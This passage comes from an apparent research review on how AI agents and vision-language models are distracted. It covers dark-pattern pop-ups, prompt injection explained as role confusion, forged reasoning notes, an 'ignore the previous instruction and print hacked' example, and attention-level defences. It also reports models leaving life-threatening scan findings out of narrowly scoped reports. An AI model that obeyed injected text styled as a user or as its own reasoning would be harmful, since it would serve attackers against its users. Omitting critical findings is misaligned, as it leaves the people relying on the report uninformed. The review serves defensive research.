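The strong agents had a different problem, which came from trying to finish the task. Many dark patterns appear early in a task as a dialogue box that the agent must deal with before it can continue. The quickest way past is often the large button that accepts the offer, so an agent trying to finish will tend to press it. Ersoy and colleagues therefore describe dark patterns as barriers that can add up. Skyvern ignored one guilt-inducing pop-up when it appeared alone, but complied with it when two more obstacles followed. The Browser Use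 agent ignored a political advertisement shown alone, but clicked the advertisement's donation button when three other dark patterns were also active.

In another test, they changed the appearance and code of a subscription pop-up, for example by replacing the words on its buttons with pictures of those words. The three agents that had previously fallen for it generally did so equally or less often, but they also completed fewer tasks. It seems that an agent has to understand an offer to be misled by it. Visual prominence alone does not easily explain this, though the test covered only one pop-up and a few runs.

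Barriers also complicate the resemblance reading. The booking agent can ignore the Venice banner, so it has no task reason to click it. But if the offer covers the timetable, the agent has to press something, and pressing the wrong button may be a bad decision about how to continue rather than a lapse of attention. Ma and colleagues note that pop-ups can block the right actions by covering the screen. Obstruction is therefore poor evidence of capture, even though it was the most effective kind of dark pattern in *DECEPTICON*, where it succeeded against agents between 86 and 100 per cent of the time.

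Pop-ups can also be almost harmless. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) inserted them into text descriptions of the screen and recorded the agent's next action. Eleven of thirteen models went wrong in about 2 per cent of cases or fewer. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 8 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 15 per cent. The paper attributes the difference from earlier studies that used screenshots to the form of the input. This fits *SusBench*, where agents that received HTML rarely fell for pop-ups.

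### Text that sounds like the user

The distractors discussed so far have mostly resembled what the task required. Prompt injection depends on text that resembles instructions from the user.

The instruction hierarchy relies on labels in the model's input that mark each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that injections succeed because models judge the source of text largely by how it sounds rather than by its label.

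They tested this with role probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's hidden states, the intermediate lists of numbers it computes for each token. Ordinary conversations are unsuitable for training a probe to detect labels because text with a user label nearly always sounds like a user, so the probe might learn to recognize the style and ignore the label.

Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking neutral passages from the web and putting identical copies under five labels: system, user, private reasoning, answer and tool. Since the words were the same each time, the probe could tell the copies apart only by the effect of the label on the hidden states. For a token *t* with hidden state hₜ, the probe estimates the probability of each role. The probability of the user role is the token's "Userness":

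Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

The probe also gives a "Toolness" score and similar scores for the other roles. It worked on real dialogue as long as the labels were correct, even though its training data included no real dialogue.

Ye and colleagues then tested text whose style did not match its label. They put messages that real users had written to chatbots under a tool label, as happens when someone hides a request in a web page. Userness stayed between 76 and 88 per cent in the four models tested, and Toolness never exceeded 20 per cent. If the models had gone by the label, Userness should have dropped to almost nothing.

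The probe had learned only how labels change the hidden states, so the style of a user's message must change them in much the same way as a user label. This is probably because label and style almost always agree in the conversations models learn from, so training does little to make them represent the two separately. Style is also present throughout a message, while the label appears only at its edge.

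Ye and colleagues' results show that style usually outweighs the trace that role labels leave inside the model when the two conflict. This is worrying, but it doesn't support their stronger conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist there. They could train the probe only because labels leave a detectable trace when the words are the same.

They studied forged reasoning to find out whether the confusion affects behaviour. Reasoning models normally act on the conclusions of their own private notes. An attacker can imitate the style of these notes in a message or web page that also contains a harmful request. Forged notes with absurd justifications succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for plausible ones, so the quality of the argument mattered little.

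Ye and colleagues then had another model reword the forged notes, keeping the argument but removing the phrases and sentence structure typical of the target model's reasoning. The success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. The probe's estimate of the probability that the forged text was the model's own reasoning fell from 79 to 29 per cent. The model's genuine reasoning scored only 68 per cent, so the original forgeries were more typical of its style than its own reasoning was. Rewording may have changed more than the intended features, but such a large fall with the same argument is strong evidence that style matters.

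Ye and colleagues also tested ordinary injections, in which a web page that the agent has been asked to summarize contains a command to send a private file elsewhere. Users have no single style that could be removed, so the researchers varied the text around the command. They wrote 212 versions of that text, some of which stated outright that the command came from the user. They kept the command the same throughout and measured Userness on the command alone.

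Over 1,000 attempts, the injections' success rate rose from 2 per cent in the group with the lowest Userness to 70 per cent in the group with the highest. The relationship also held among the versions that all claimed to come from the user. The injections were written to produce a range of confusion, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current agents obey injections in practice.

This is good evidence that confusion about roles predicts obedience, but weaker evidence that it causes obedience. Text that claims more convincingly to come from the user might raise Userness and also persuade the agent by some other route. To separate these effects, researchers would have to change the role signal in the hidden states directly, without changing the text, and see whether the agent still obeyed.

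### How far the comparison with people holds

Folk and Remington's best evidence came from keeping the cue the same and changing what people were looking for. The machine studies instead keep the task the same and change the distractor. This can show that similar material does more harm, but not that the harm depends on the agent's current goal. Some hard negatives may mislead an agent whatever its task, because they are long, confident or false.

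The railway site could supply the missing test. The page would stay the same for every task, showing trains on Friday and Saturday and an offer for a weekend in Venice. Some users would ask for a train, others for a short holiday on a fixed budget that rules out Venice. If agents are captured by what resembles their current goal, the wrong train should mislead them mainly in the first task and the Venice offer mainly in the second. The offer should appear beside the timetable and never cover it, so that an agent can always ignore it.

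Role confusion also differs from goal-contingent capture because it does not depend on the current task. A person who stops looking for red soon stops noticing irrelevant red things, but an agent's readiness to obey text that sounds like it came from a user comes from its training, and it remains whether the user wants a train ticket or a summary of the news. The nearer parallel in people is selection history, such as colours that once earned a payment still attracting attention.

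The laboratory tasks have no counterpart to authority. A red circle can delay someone's search for a green one, but it can't give them something else to search for. When an agent mistakes a line on a web page for its user's request, it gains a new goal, which it may then pursue without distraction. Better goal-directed control would not help, because it would only make the agent more effective at carrying out the wrong person's instructions.

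## The case that trained models already follow the goal, sometimes too narrowly

The shopping agents in *SusBench* almost never picked an option just because a website had made its button prominent, but they often left unwanted extras selected and missed fees. Both results fit the third reading of the machine evidence, that capture is rare and overly narrow focus is the bigger risk.

### Where models look when the goal changes

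In a classic demonstration, Alfred Yarbus showed viewers the same painting with different instructions, such as to estimate the ages of the people in it or to remember their clothes. The viewers' eye movements changed with the instruction. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tried something similar on two models that accept pictures and text, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it.

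The test used 4,887 photographs with existing human eye-movement data. Ten people had searched the photographs for an object, such as a clock or a sink, and another ten had studied them for a memory test, a task Zhang calls free viewing. The models received similar instructions. For search, the prompt told them to point to the target if it was clearly visible, and otherwise to every place they would examine before deciding. For free viewing, it asked where they would naturally look while memorizing the scene.

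Zhang collected 20 answers per photograph, kept up to five points from each, and blurred them into a map. The table shows the average correlation between these maps and maps of where people had looked.

| Model's task | People's task | Qwen, target present | Qwen, target absent | Gemma, target present | Gemma, target absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Search | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
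| Search | Free viewing | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Free viewing | Free viewing | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Free viewing | Search | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

In every column, the models' maps match people's better when both had the same task. The photographs didn't change, so the difference must come from the instruction.

The scenes without the target are the stricter test. If the picture contains a stop sign, people look at it and the model points at it, so a correlation of 0.73 may show only that the model can locate a named object. To search for a bottle that isn't there, the model has to work out where one would be, for example near the table. The missing objects suited their scenes (a sink in a kitchen, say), so people couldn't rule them out at a glance. Qwen's correlation falls to 0.45 in these scenes, still more than twice its correlation with free viewing. DeepGaze II,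 a model trained on human gaze, reached 0.30 on the same kind of search, and a model trained on eye movements from this dataset reached 0.54.

This is good evidence that the goal changes what the models select. It is weaker evidence about distraction, because Zhang asked the models where they *would* look. A model could answer from general knowledge about where bottles stand, even if that knowledge doesn't control what it uses in a real task. In the searches, the order of the models' points was almost unrelated to the order in which people looked. Qwen often concluded that the target was absent, then listed plausible places for it. The photographs also contained nothing added to stand out, so the models had no particular distractor to ignore.

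A model's attention can also change strongly with its task without matching where people look. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four small captioning models and compared their attention weights with the gaze of 49 people. The two tasks were to describe a picture and to say what someone in it was paying attention to. The attention maps of models that generated captions with a transformer changed more between tasks than people's gaze did, but they matched human gaze less well than those of models with an older design. Each model had extra training before the second task, so the change doesn't show how it would respond to a new instruction alone.

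### Visual-search tests

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of visual search. In feature search, the target, such as a red T among black Ts, differs from everything else in one simple property, and people find it about equally fast however many letters there are. In conjunction search, the target, such as a red T among red Ls and black Ts, can be identified only by a combination of properties, and people take longer with each extra letter.

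Early results on models were mixed. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) found in *I Spy With My Model's Eye* that GPT-4o correctly identified which quarter of an image contained an odd-coloured digit 85 per cent of the time, even with up to 99 other digits present. But Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) report in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* that the same model scored only 47.6 per cent on a benchmark of items that stand out to people by colour, brightness or orientation. Since the benchmark asked about the odd items directly, these misses were failures of perception rather than of narrow focus.

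Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, tested newer models. Their response times aren't meaningful, so Wick counted the reasoning tokens they wrote before answering. Every model was perfect at feature search. In conjunction search with 32 letters, GPT-4o and o4-mini were at about chance, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens for each extra letter in conjunction search when the target was present, and hardly any more in feature search, which is roughly the human pattern.

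The match does not hold when the target is missing. People's search time then grows 2.8 times as fast with each extra letter as when the target is present, because they have to check more of the display before they can conclude it is absent. GPT-5.5's reasoning grew more slowly when the target was missing, by 2.9 tokens per letter compared with 5.0 when it was present. Wick suggests that the models are not searching item by item as people do. But this reversal was not consistent. When GPT-5.5 had to find a T among Ls and all the letters were black, its reasoning grew faster with the target missing, as people's search time does, by 12.5 tokens per letter compared with 3.8.

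Claude Opus 4.8 usually wrote only a few reasoning tokens, so we can learn little from its token counts. When every bar in a display was vertical, the model was no better than chance (51 right out of 100) at confirming that none was tilted. People should find that easy, because a tilted bar stands out among vertical ones.

In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models the same images of 4 to 256 shapes and asked whether each contained a solid yellow square or, in the 3D version, a cube. The conditions that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their error rates. When the target had a unique colour, the models erred less than 5 per cent of the time, however many shapes the image contained.

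One difference between people and the models bears directly on goal-directed control. In one condition, the shapes other than the yellow target were yellow circles and blue squares. In another, they also included blue circles, so fewer of them were yellow. People found the second condition easier, probably because they could check only the yellow shapes, but the models found it harder. The models evidently didn't use the target's colour to narrow the search, which is a very basic form of goal-directed control. However, these were small models from 2025 that had to answer without reasoning first, and a model that can reason might well do better.

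### The missing singleton test

In all these search experiments, the item with a unique colour was the target. To test for capture, that item has to be irrelevant, as in the additional-singleton task. *From Visual Search to Movement Control* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) reports how often people looked first at such an item while searching for a fixed shape. In the 66 people set aside for testing, the first glance landed on the odd-coloured shape in 7.5 per cent of trials, against 14.6 per cent for an average ordinary distractor. A small model fitted to other people's eye movements reproduced this avoidance, but it is a formula for human gaze and has never learned to follow instructions.

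Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test on a vision-language model, though it would take few resources to run. Experimenters would first measure how much a red shape stands out, then have the model read the line inside a green circle, with and without the red shape elsewhere in the image.

A few studies come close to showing salience capture. In *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), models had to match a marked point in one image to one of several candidates in another. When the place that corresponded to a wrong candidate was also marked, attention weights shifted toward it, and the models sometimes chose that candidate. But the task also uses a marker to show which point matters, so an extra marker both stands out and resembles the target. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that irrelevant visual items made models less accurate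 without making them reason for longer, but salience needn't be the cause.

The best evidence against the third reading comes from a text version of the Stroop task. According to *CogBattery* (2026), models' accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent when the word and the colour agreed to 55.5 per cent when they conflicted. People's accuracy fell only from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent. On conflicting trials, models answered with the word 38 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people.

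The word isn't especially salient, so this looks more like a reading habit, which is a form of selection history, than capture by salience. The disadvantage was also much smaller for models with at least 27 billion parameters. In a task that required holding back on certain trials, none of these larger models responded on those trials, whereas people wrongly responded on 21 per cent of them. The third reading therefore fits large models much better than small ones.

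### What people miss when they concentrate

People who follow a goal closely can miss surprising things. In the standard example of inattentional blindness, a 1999 study by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watched a film and counted basketball passes. About half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Trafton Drew and colleagues later put a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla into chest scans that radiologists were searching for lung nodules. The radiologists missed it 83 per cent of the time, and many had looked straight at it.

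People also miss things that matter, in the same way that they miss a gorilla in a lung scan. In one clinical test, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists overlooked signs of iron poisoning in the eye because they had been asked whether the patient had a melanoma. The brain's ventral network can interrupt a task when something relevant appears, but evidently it doesn't always do so.

### The Inattentional Gap

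Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, looked for a similar effect in models. Shin defines the gap for each case as

gap = R(open) − R(task)

where R is 1 if the model reports a dangerous finding and 0 if it doesn't. R(open) comes from a request to report everything significant, and R(task) from a narrower request about the same case. The average includes only cases where R(open) is 1. If a model fails to report a collapsed lung even when asked openly, it may simply be unable to recognize one, and that shouldn't count as narrow focus.

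Shin wrote 64 descriptions of radiology scans by combining eight lung nodules with eight life-threatening findings, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped around a collapsed lung presses on the heart. The models reported the dangerous finding in nearly every case when given the open instruction, but in 8 to 53 per cent of cases when given the focused instruction, which was to produce a detailed work-up of the nodule.

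In a second experiment, Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to 12 chest images, varied which side it appeared on, and asked models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they could see. When describing the images, the models mentioned the star 79 to 96 per cent of the time.

| Model | Dangerous finding reported in nodule work-up | Star mentioned while counting ribs |
|---|---|---|
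| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% |

Two of the 12 images in the picture test were not X-rays and two were duplicates, though leaving these out did not change the direction of the results. GPT-4o also reported an added object 36 per cent of the time when describing images that had none, so some of its correct answers may have been luck.

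A yellow star on a grey X-ray is also close to the missing singleton test, since its colour stands out and it is irrelevant to counting ribs. But Shin recorded only whether the models mentioned the star. Testing whether it distracted them would require comparing their rib counts with and without it.

### Blindness or obedience?

Shin's focused instruction asks for detail about one thing without forbidding anything else. A doctor who received that request and noticed a tension pneumothorax would surely mention it. This makes it a fairer test than another instruction Shin tried, which was to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. The four models in the table then omitted the dangerous finding every time, but there the objection that they did what Shin told them to do is correct.

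Shin replies that people who miss the gorilla are also following an instruction, so instruction-following is how a task narrows attention, not a rival explanation. This is only partly convincing, because people who miss the gorilla are usually surprised to learn that it was there, whereas a model may detect a finding and leave it out because the user asked about something else. Shin accepts that the gap concerns what models report and makes no claim about what they perceive.

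Another of Shin's experiments suggests that the length of the reply matters. When the request contained one question about the nodule, replies averaged 189 characters and almost never included the dangerous finding. With three questions, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the finding 88 per cent of the time, though the OpenAI models still never did. Reasoning models could test the objection better. If a model's private reasoning mentions the pneumothorax and its reply doesn't, the model noticed the finding but answered only what it was asked.

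The scoring is a more practical concern. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply mentioned the finding, and both were also among the models tested. They agreed closely, and using only GPT-4o mini to judge Haiku's replies changed no rate by more than five percentage points. But they read only the first 1,500 characters of each reply, so they would have missed a warning at the end of a long work-up. When Shin repeated the test three weeks later with complete replies, the two OpenAI models reported the finding in 19 to 20 per cent of cases, about double the original figures. The original 8 per cent is therefore probably too low, though the gap is still very large.

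The models in the table are also old, especially the two from OpenAI. Shin ran 24 of the scenarios on three stronger models, with very different results. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the finding in at most 9 per cent of cases under the narrower instructions. GPT-5 never reported it, but often used up its output allowance on reasoning, which left only nine usable comparisons for the focused instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83 to 96 per cent of cases, and still in 96 per cent when the prompt explicitly forbade safety warnings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 differed so much that guessing how the newer models behave is risky.

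No independent group appears to have repeated the study. The most similar work is an earlier paper. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 and five other models requests that conflicted with a picture in unstated ways, such as a question about an object that wasn't there. According to Shin's summary, the models tended to comply instead of pointing out the problem, although they could recognize it when explicitly prompted. This suggests that they were following the request rather than failing to see the problem.

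Shin's remedy is to have a second model check the narrow report against the original description for any critical findings the report left out. In 24 scenarios where GPT-4o mini never mentioned the danger on its own, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it every time. This is less surprising given that models asked openly had already reported nearly all of these findings.

The checker also raised a false alarm in 3 of 24 cases that contained no hidden danger. If 10 of every 1,000 scans contained an unexpected emergency, then at these rates the checker would catch all 10 and raise about 124 false alarms. That may be worthwhile in a hospital, but the staff would have to keep reading the alarms.

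### Agents that pass over the answer

The radiology models at least completed their assigned task. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) show in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* that narrow focus can also make an agent fail at its own task. In three agent benchmarks, they placed a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it. In two of them, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's folder. In the third, AppWorld, where agents run errands through simulated apps, it was available through a command documented as returning the complete solution.

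| Benchmark | Runs in which agents came across the solution | Runs in which they opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday errands) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The agents could use the solutions when someone pointed them out. When prompted to find and run the file on Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so in 95 per cent of runs, and its success rate rose from 56 to 82 per cent.

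Engländer and colleagues found little evidence that the agents passed over the file because they thought using it would be cheating or suspected a trap. They had another model check what the agents wrote in the three turns after each discovery. It found no case of suspicion, and agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 5 per cent of the missed opportunities. On SWE-Bench, over 96 per cent of the agents that passed over the file never mentioned it. Shin's study lacks this check. The results suggest that the agents were closer to overlooking the file than to deliberately obeying their instructions, although written reasoning can leave out a model's real reasons.

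These results are hard to explain under the resemblance reading. On that reading, a file that appears to contain the answer should be a very strong distractor, but agents mostly ignored it. This may be partly because a hard negative is usually in the text the model has to answer from, whereas an agent has to decide to open a file.

On Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning level from low to high increased its use of the solution from 11 to 37 per cent of runs. Instructing the agent to investigate every file also helped, and it improved results on the original tasks, where no solution was available. But in *DECEPTICON*, a larger reasoning budget made Gemini-2.5-Flash much more likely to fall for dark patterns. Extra reasoning may lead an agent to consider misleading promotions as well as useful files.

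So ignoring more is not always better. A booking agent that reads only the timetable will never click on the Venice banner, but it will also miss a notice further up the page and book a cancelled train. But an agent that opens everything labelled important will eventually open a prompt injection. A fair test therefore has to count both missed notices and followed distractors.

An agent can report something without acting on it. It can tell the user in one sentence that the site has a notice about Friday's trains, without obeying anything in the notice. Claude Opus 4.8 did much the same when it opened its report by saying it couldn't ethically ignore a critical finding, even though the request was only about the nodule.

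## Does attention inside the network explain distraction?

A booking agent that picks the Saturday train could have gone wrong at two points. The Saturday row may have drawn attention weight away from the Friday row, so the network made too little use of the right fare. Or the network may have processed both rows adequately but selected the wrong one in its later layers. Both errors produce the same behaviour, so to tell them apart, researchers need a model whose internal numbers they can read and ideally change.

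### Dilution

The case for blaming attention weights starts from the fact that every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one relevant token has a score 5 higher than each of *n* irrelevant tokens. The softmax then gives it

weight = e⁵ / (e⁵ + n) ≈ 148 / (148 + n)

| Irrelevant tokens | Weight on the relevant token | Lead needed to keep 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 7.3 |
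| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.6 |

The formula also suggests why hard negatives do so much harm. A distractor token that scores as high as the relevant one takes as much weight as 148 ordinary irrelevant tokens. Adding one such distractor to the first row would cut the relevant token's weight from 60 to 37 per cent. Models of biased competition in the brain use a similar division.

This simple model leaves out several things. Training can enlarge the relevant token's lead, which has to grow only with the logarithm of *n*. Many heads also put spare weight on a particular token. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is usually the token that marks the start of the text, so an irrelevant sentence may take its weight from there rather than from the relevant token. A small weight on the relevant token also matters less if the irrelevant tokens' values are close to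 zero. Finally, a large model has thousands of heads, and some may keep attending to the relevant token.

One experiment counts against simple dilution, at least in short prompts. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put between 1 and 300 tokens of irrelevant text before a question. The damage levelled off at about 50 tokens, although in the simple model, going from 50 to 300 would cut the relevant token's weight from 75 to 33 per cent. Dilution could still matter in much longer inputs, such as the 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare that made reasoning models stop checking early.

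### Attention during prompt injection

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) provided some of the earliest evidence that attention moves. In five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers measured how much attention weight the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its reply, gave to the original instruction. When the input contained an injected instruction, such as to ignore the previous one and print "hacked", some attention heads shifted weight from the original instruction to the injected one. This shift was larger for the kinds of injection that succeeded more often.

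This is a correlation. Any added text must receive some attention weight, and Hung and colleagues selected the heads whose weights differed most between clean and injected prompts. The shift could also be a result of the hijack, if earlier layers had already determined that the model would follow the injected instruction and the later heads only reflected that.

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) masked attention to the injected text in Qwen3.5-27B. Masking it in mid-to-late layers reversed 9 of 28 successful hijacks (32 per cent), compared with 4 (14 per cent) in earlier layers and 3 (11 per cent) in the last ones. Since the mask changed only attention, attention to the injected text must have helped to cause some of those hijacks. Most hijacks still succeeded with the mask in place, perhaps because information from the injected text had already spread to other tokens. With only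 28 cases, the difference between 9 and 4 could be chance.

Shilov and colleagues made a more precise change in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave every head a set of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that scale its attention to trusted text, such as the user's request, and to untrusted text from tools. They trained only these 46,080 gates. The share of injections that succeeded fell from 23.1 to 0.9 per cent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with injections hidden in the tools' output.

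This is good evidence that changing attention is enough to stop a model from obeying, but weaker evidence that misplaced attention is why the unprotected model obeyed. If the heads that act on instructions can't take in a piece of text, the model won't follow it, whatever the original fault was.

The gates made most heads give less weight to untrusted text and a minority give it more. To find out what the minority did, Shilov and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, summarize emails and flag any injected instructions.

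| Gates switched on | Injections flagged | Injections obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 0.86% |
| Only those that lower attention to untrusted text | 3.6% | 0.31% |
| Only those that raise it | 28.2% | 0.32% |
| All | 3.1% | 0.37% |

Extra attention to an injection helped the model recognize it but did not make the model obey it more often. However, the version with all its gates on rarely warned the user that someone had tampered with the email.

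### The Intrusion Pathway

An injection gives the model a competing instruction, but Kukreja and colleagues studied distraction by added text that gives no instructions and suggests no answer. They used five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and distinguished five kinds of context. The table shows how each kind affected the prompt "The capital of Germany is".

| Kind of context | Text placed before the prompt | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
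|---|---|---|
| Golden (gives the answer) | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual (gives a wrong answer) | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
| Related (same relation, other country) | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 |

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the logit for "Berlin" falls by 1.1, its odds relative to any word whose logit stays the same drop to a third of what they were. On average over many questions, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the models and raised it by 0.5 in the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B.

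The evidence did not support the obvious explanations for the distraction. The information that the network adds to the word "Germany" during processing was still there. In the middle layers, the attention heads that find answers in useful text gave unrelated text only about 1 per cent of their weight, compared with 19 to 27 per cent for the answer in a golden sentence. By that measure, the sentence about computers was already receiving almost no attention, yet the model's support for "Berlin" fell.

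Kukreja and colleagues then intervened in two ways on all the heads in the middle third of the layers, at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. When they blocked the heads from attending to the irrelevant text, the right answer's logit rose by at most 0.17. When they let the heads attend to the text but replaced their outputs with those from the same question asked alone, they recovered 41 to 90 per cent of the lost logit in the same four models. In Qwen2.5-7B, short irrelevant text had not lowered the logit, and there was no clear recovery after long text.

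The difference makes sense if, by the middle layers, the irrelevant text has already altered the representations of the tokens after it, including the words of the question. Heads that can no longer read the irrelevant text directly would still read those altered representations, whereas replacing the outputs removes both the direct and the indirect influence. However, the replacement outputs come from a clean prompt and add their own support for "Berlin", so the experiment shows where the loss can be repaired but not where it began. The repair also reduces the influence of helpful context. When the context was a golden sentence, it removed between 33 and 87 per cent of the benefit.

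To find a narrower target, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head *h* an intrusion score:

score(h) = average of a × max(0, C_clean − C_irrelevant)

Here *a* is the head's attention weight from the last position to the irrelevant text, and C is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit, measured without and with that text. If a head puts 20 per cent of its attention on the text and its contribution falls from 1.5 to 1.0, it scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on that prompt. A head that attends to the text but supports the right answer as strongly as before scores zero. Most of the high-scoring "intrusion heads" are late in the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of the top 20 are in the last third.

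The score shows only that attention and lost support occur together, so the researchers looked at what these heads were passing on. What came from the irrelevant text promoted words such as "Computers" but had almost no effect on "Berlin". The loss came from what the heads drew from the question and the last position, which now supported "Berlin" less. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, nearly all the attention weight that the irrelevant text gained came from the start-of-text token. The question's tokens kept most of their weight, which suggests that the information they held had changed.

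They also tested whether dilution causes the distraction. They scaled up everything that twenty intrusion heads drew from outside the irrelevant text, by exactly enough to make up for the weight that text had taken. If dilution in these heads were the cause, this should have fixed the problem. But the probability of the right answer rose by at most 4 per cent in relative terms (from 50 to 52 per cent, for example) in the four larger models, and by up to 15 per cent in GPT-2 XL, the smallest and oldest.

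The most practical result comes from masking about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1 per cent of the total, so that they cannot read the context from the last position. Kukreja and colleagues chose the heads using simple facts, left out any that also help to find answers in useful text, and masked the same heads on four other tasks: two sets of arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences, one set of questions about encyclopedia articles, and one about medical abstracts. The mask recovered 57 per cent of the lost accuracy on average, ranging from 48.5 to 63.3 per cent across the tasks. Masking the top twenty heads, including some that also read useful text, recovered only 30.5 per cent.

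This is causal evidence that a few heads cause much of the harm, but it is hard to reconcile with the results on simple facts, where masking twenty intrusion heads hardly changed the right answer's probability in Llama, Mistral or Qwen. Small effects may add up over a long chain of arithmetic, but Kukreja and colleagues don't show that they do. They also report that replacing the network's entire state at the last position with a clean one recovered 97.6 per cent of the lost accuracy. They made the swap with only two layers left to run, when the network has nearly finished working out its answer, so the recovery is less impressive than it sounds.

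### When attention and damage come apart

A warning that gets more attention weight can give less protection, which suggests that distraction is not simply a contest for attention weight. *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) examines language models that grade students' work, where a student can add a line telling the grader to award full marks. It compares three defensive instructions in Qwen3-4B. The instruction that received the most attention (0.090) reduced attention to the student's injected line by about 32 per cent, while one that received less (0.073) reduced it by 54.5 per cent. The more effective instruction came before the student's answer and told the model to treat what followed as data, whereas the other came after the answer.

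The order and wording seem to have mattered more than the amount of attention. But Li and colleagues measured protection in this comparison by attention to the injected line, not by the grades, so the comparison can't show which instruction best prevented cheating. They also averaged attention over every head and layer in one small model, which could hide the effect of a few decisive heads.

Misspelt words provide a better test because they attract attention and researchers can undo the effect piece by piece. A typing error breaks a familiar word into unusual fragments. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that these fragments often receive a disproportionate share of the attention weight. In one arithmetic problem, they received 67 per cent, and the model answered 4 instead of 14.

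Zhu and colleagues then reran the misspelt problems using the attention scores from the correctly spelt version, the contents of its tokens, or both. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each change recovered. A negative number means accuracy fell further.

| Restored | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
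| Token contents only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

With 100 problems per cell, the figures are rough, especially for Qwen, which had lost only 14 percentage points. Still, restoring attention alone helped none of the four models and clearly harmed three. Directing an attention head to the right word doesn't help if the word's representation is wrong. Restoring both attention and representations recovered 45 to 71 per cent of the loss in the three models other than Qwen, so attention did matter once the representations were right.

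A misspelt word in the question is part of the task, not a distractor. But Zhu and colleagues also took arithmetic problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and misspelt either that sentence or an equally long stretch of the relevant text. Attention moved to the misspelt words in both cases. Accuracy fell by 21 points when the relevant text was misspelt, but by only 2.5 points, which could be chance, when the irrelevant sentence was. This result fits poorly with the first reading, on which whatever stands out captures the agent, because the misspelt distractor drew attention weight with little effect on accuracy.

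*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an even clearer separation between attention and output, though not with distractors. The experimenters edited a model's internal states so that it wrote about a topic other than the one requested. The model gave the requested topic more attention than usual, but it wrote about the inserted topic every time, whether or not the experimenters removed that attention.

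### Markers in images

Where a model directs its attention within an image can strongly affect its accuracy. In *Seen but Unsaid*, models matched a marked point in one image to a candidate in another, and a small set of heads compared the two images (32 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B). The paper spread these heads' attention over the first image evenly or shuffled it, while keeping its total weight the same. Accuracy fell by 15 to 32 points on two of the three tasks: matching identical shapes and finding the same point in two views of a scene. Doing the same to other heads, including ones with similar amounts of attention, lowered accuracy by at most 7 points.

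These heads appear to use markers to narrow the search to a few places, then weight those places by how well their content matches. In one pair of images, 38 per cent of the attention from a wrong candidate went to the marked point, and only 0.1 per cent went to the unmarked place it corresponded to. Once that place also had a marker, it received 36 per cent, and the model chose that candidate instead.

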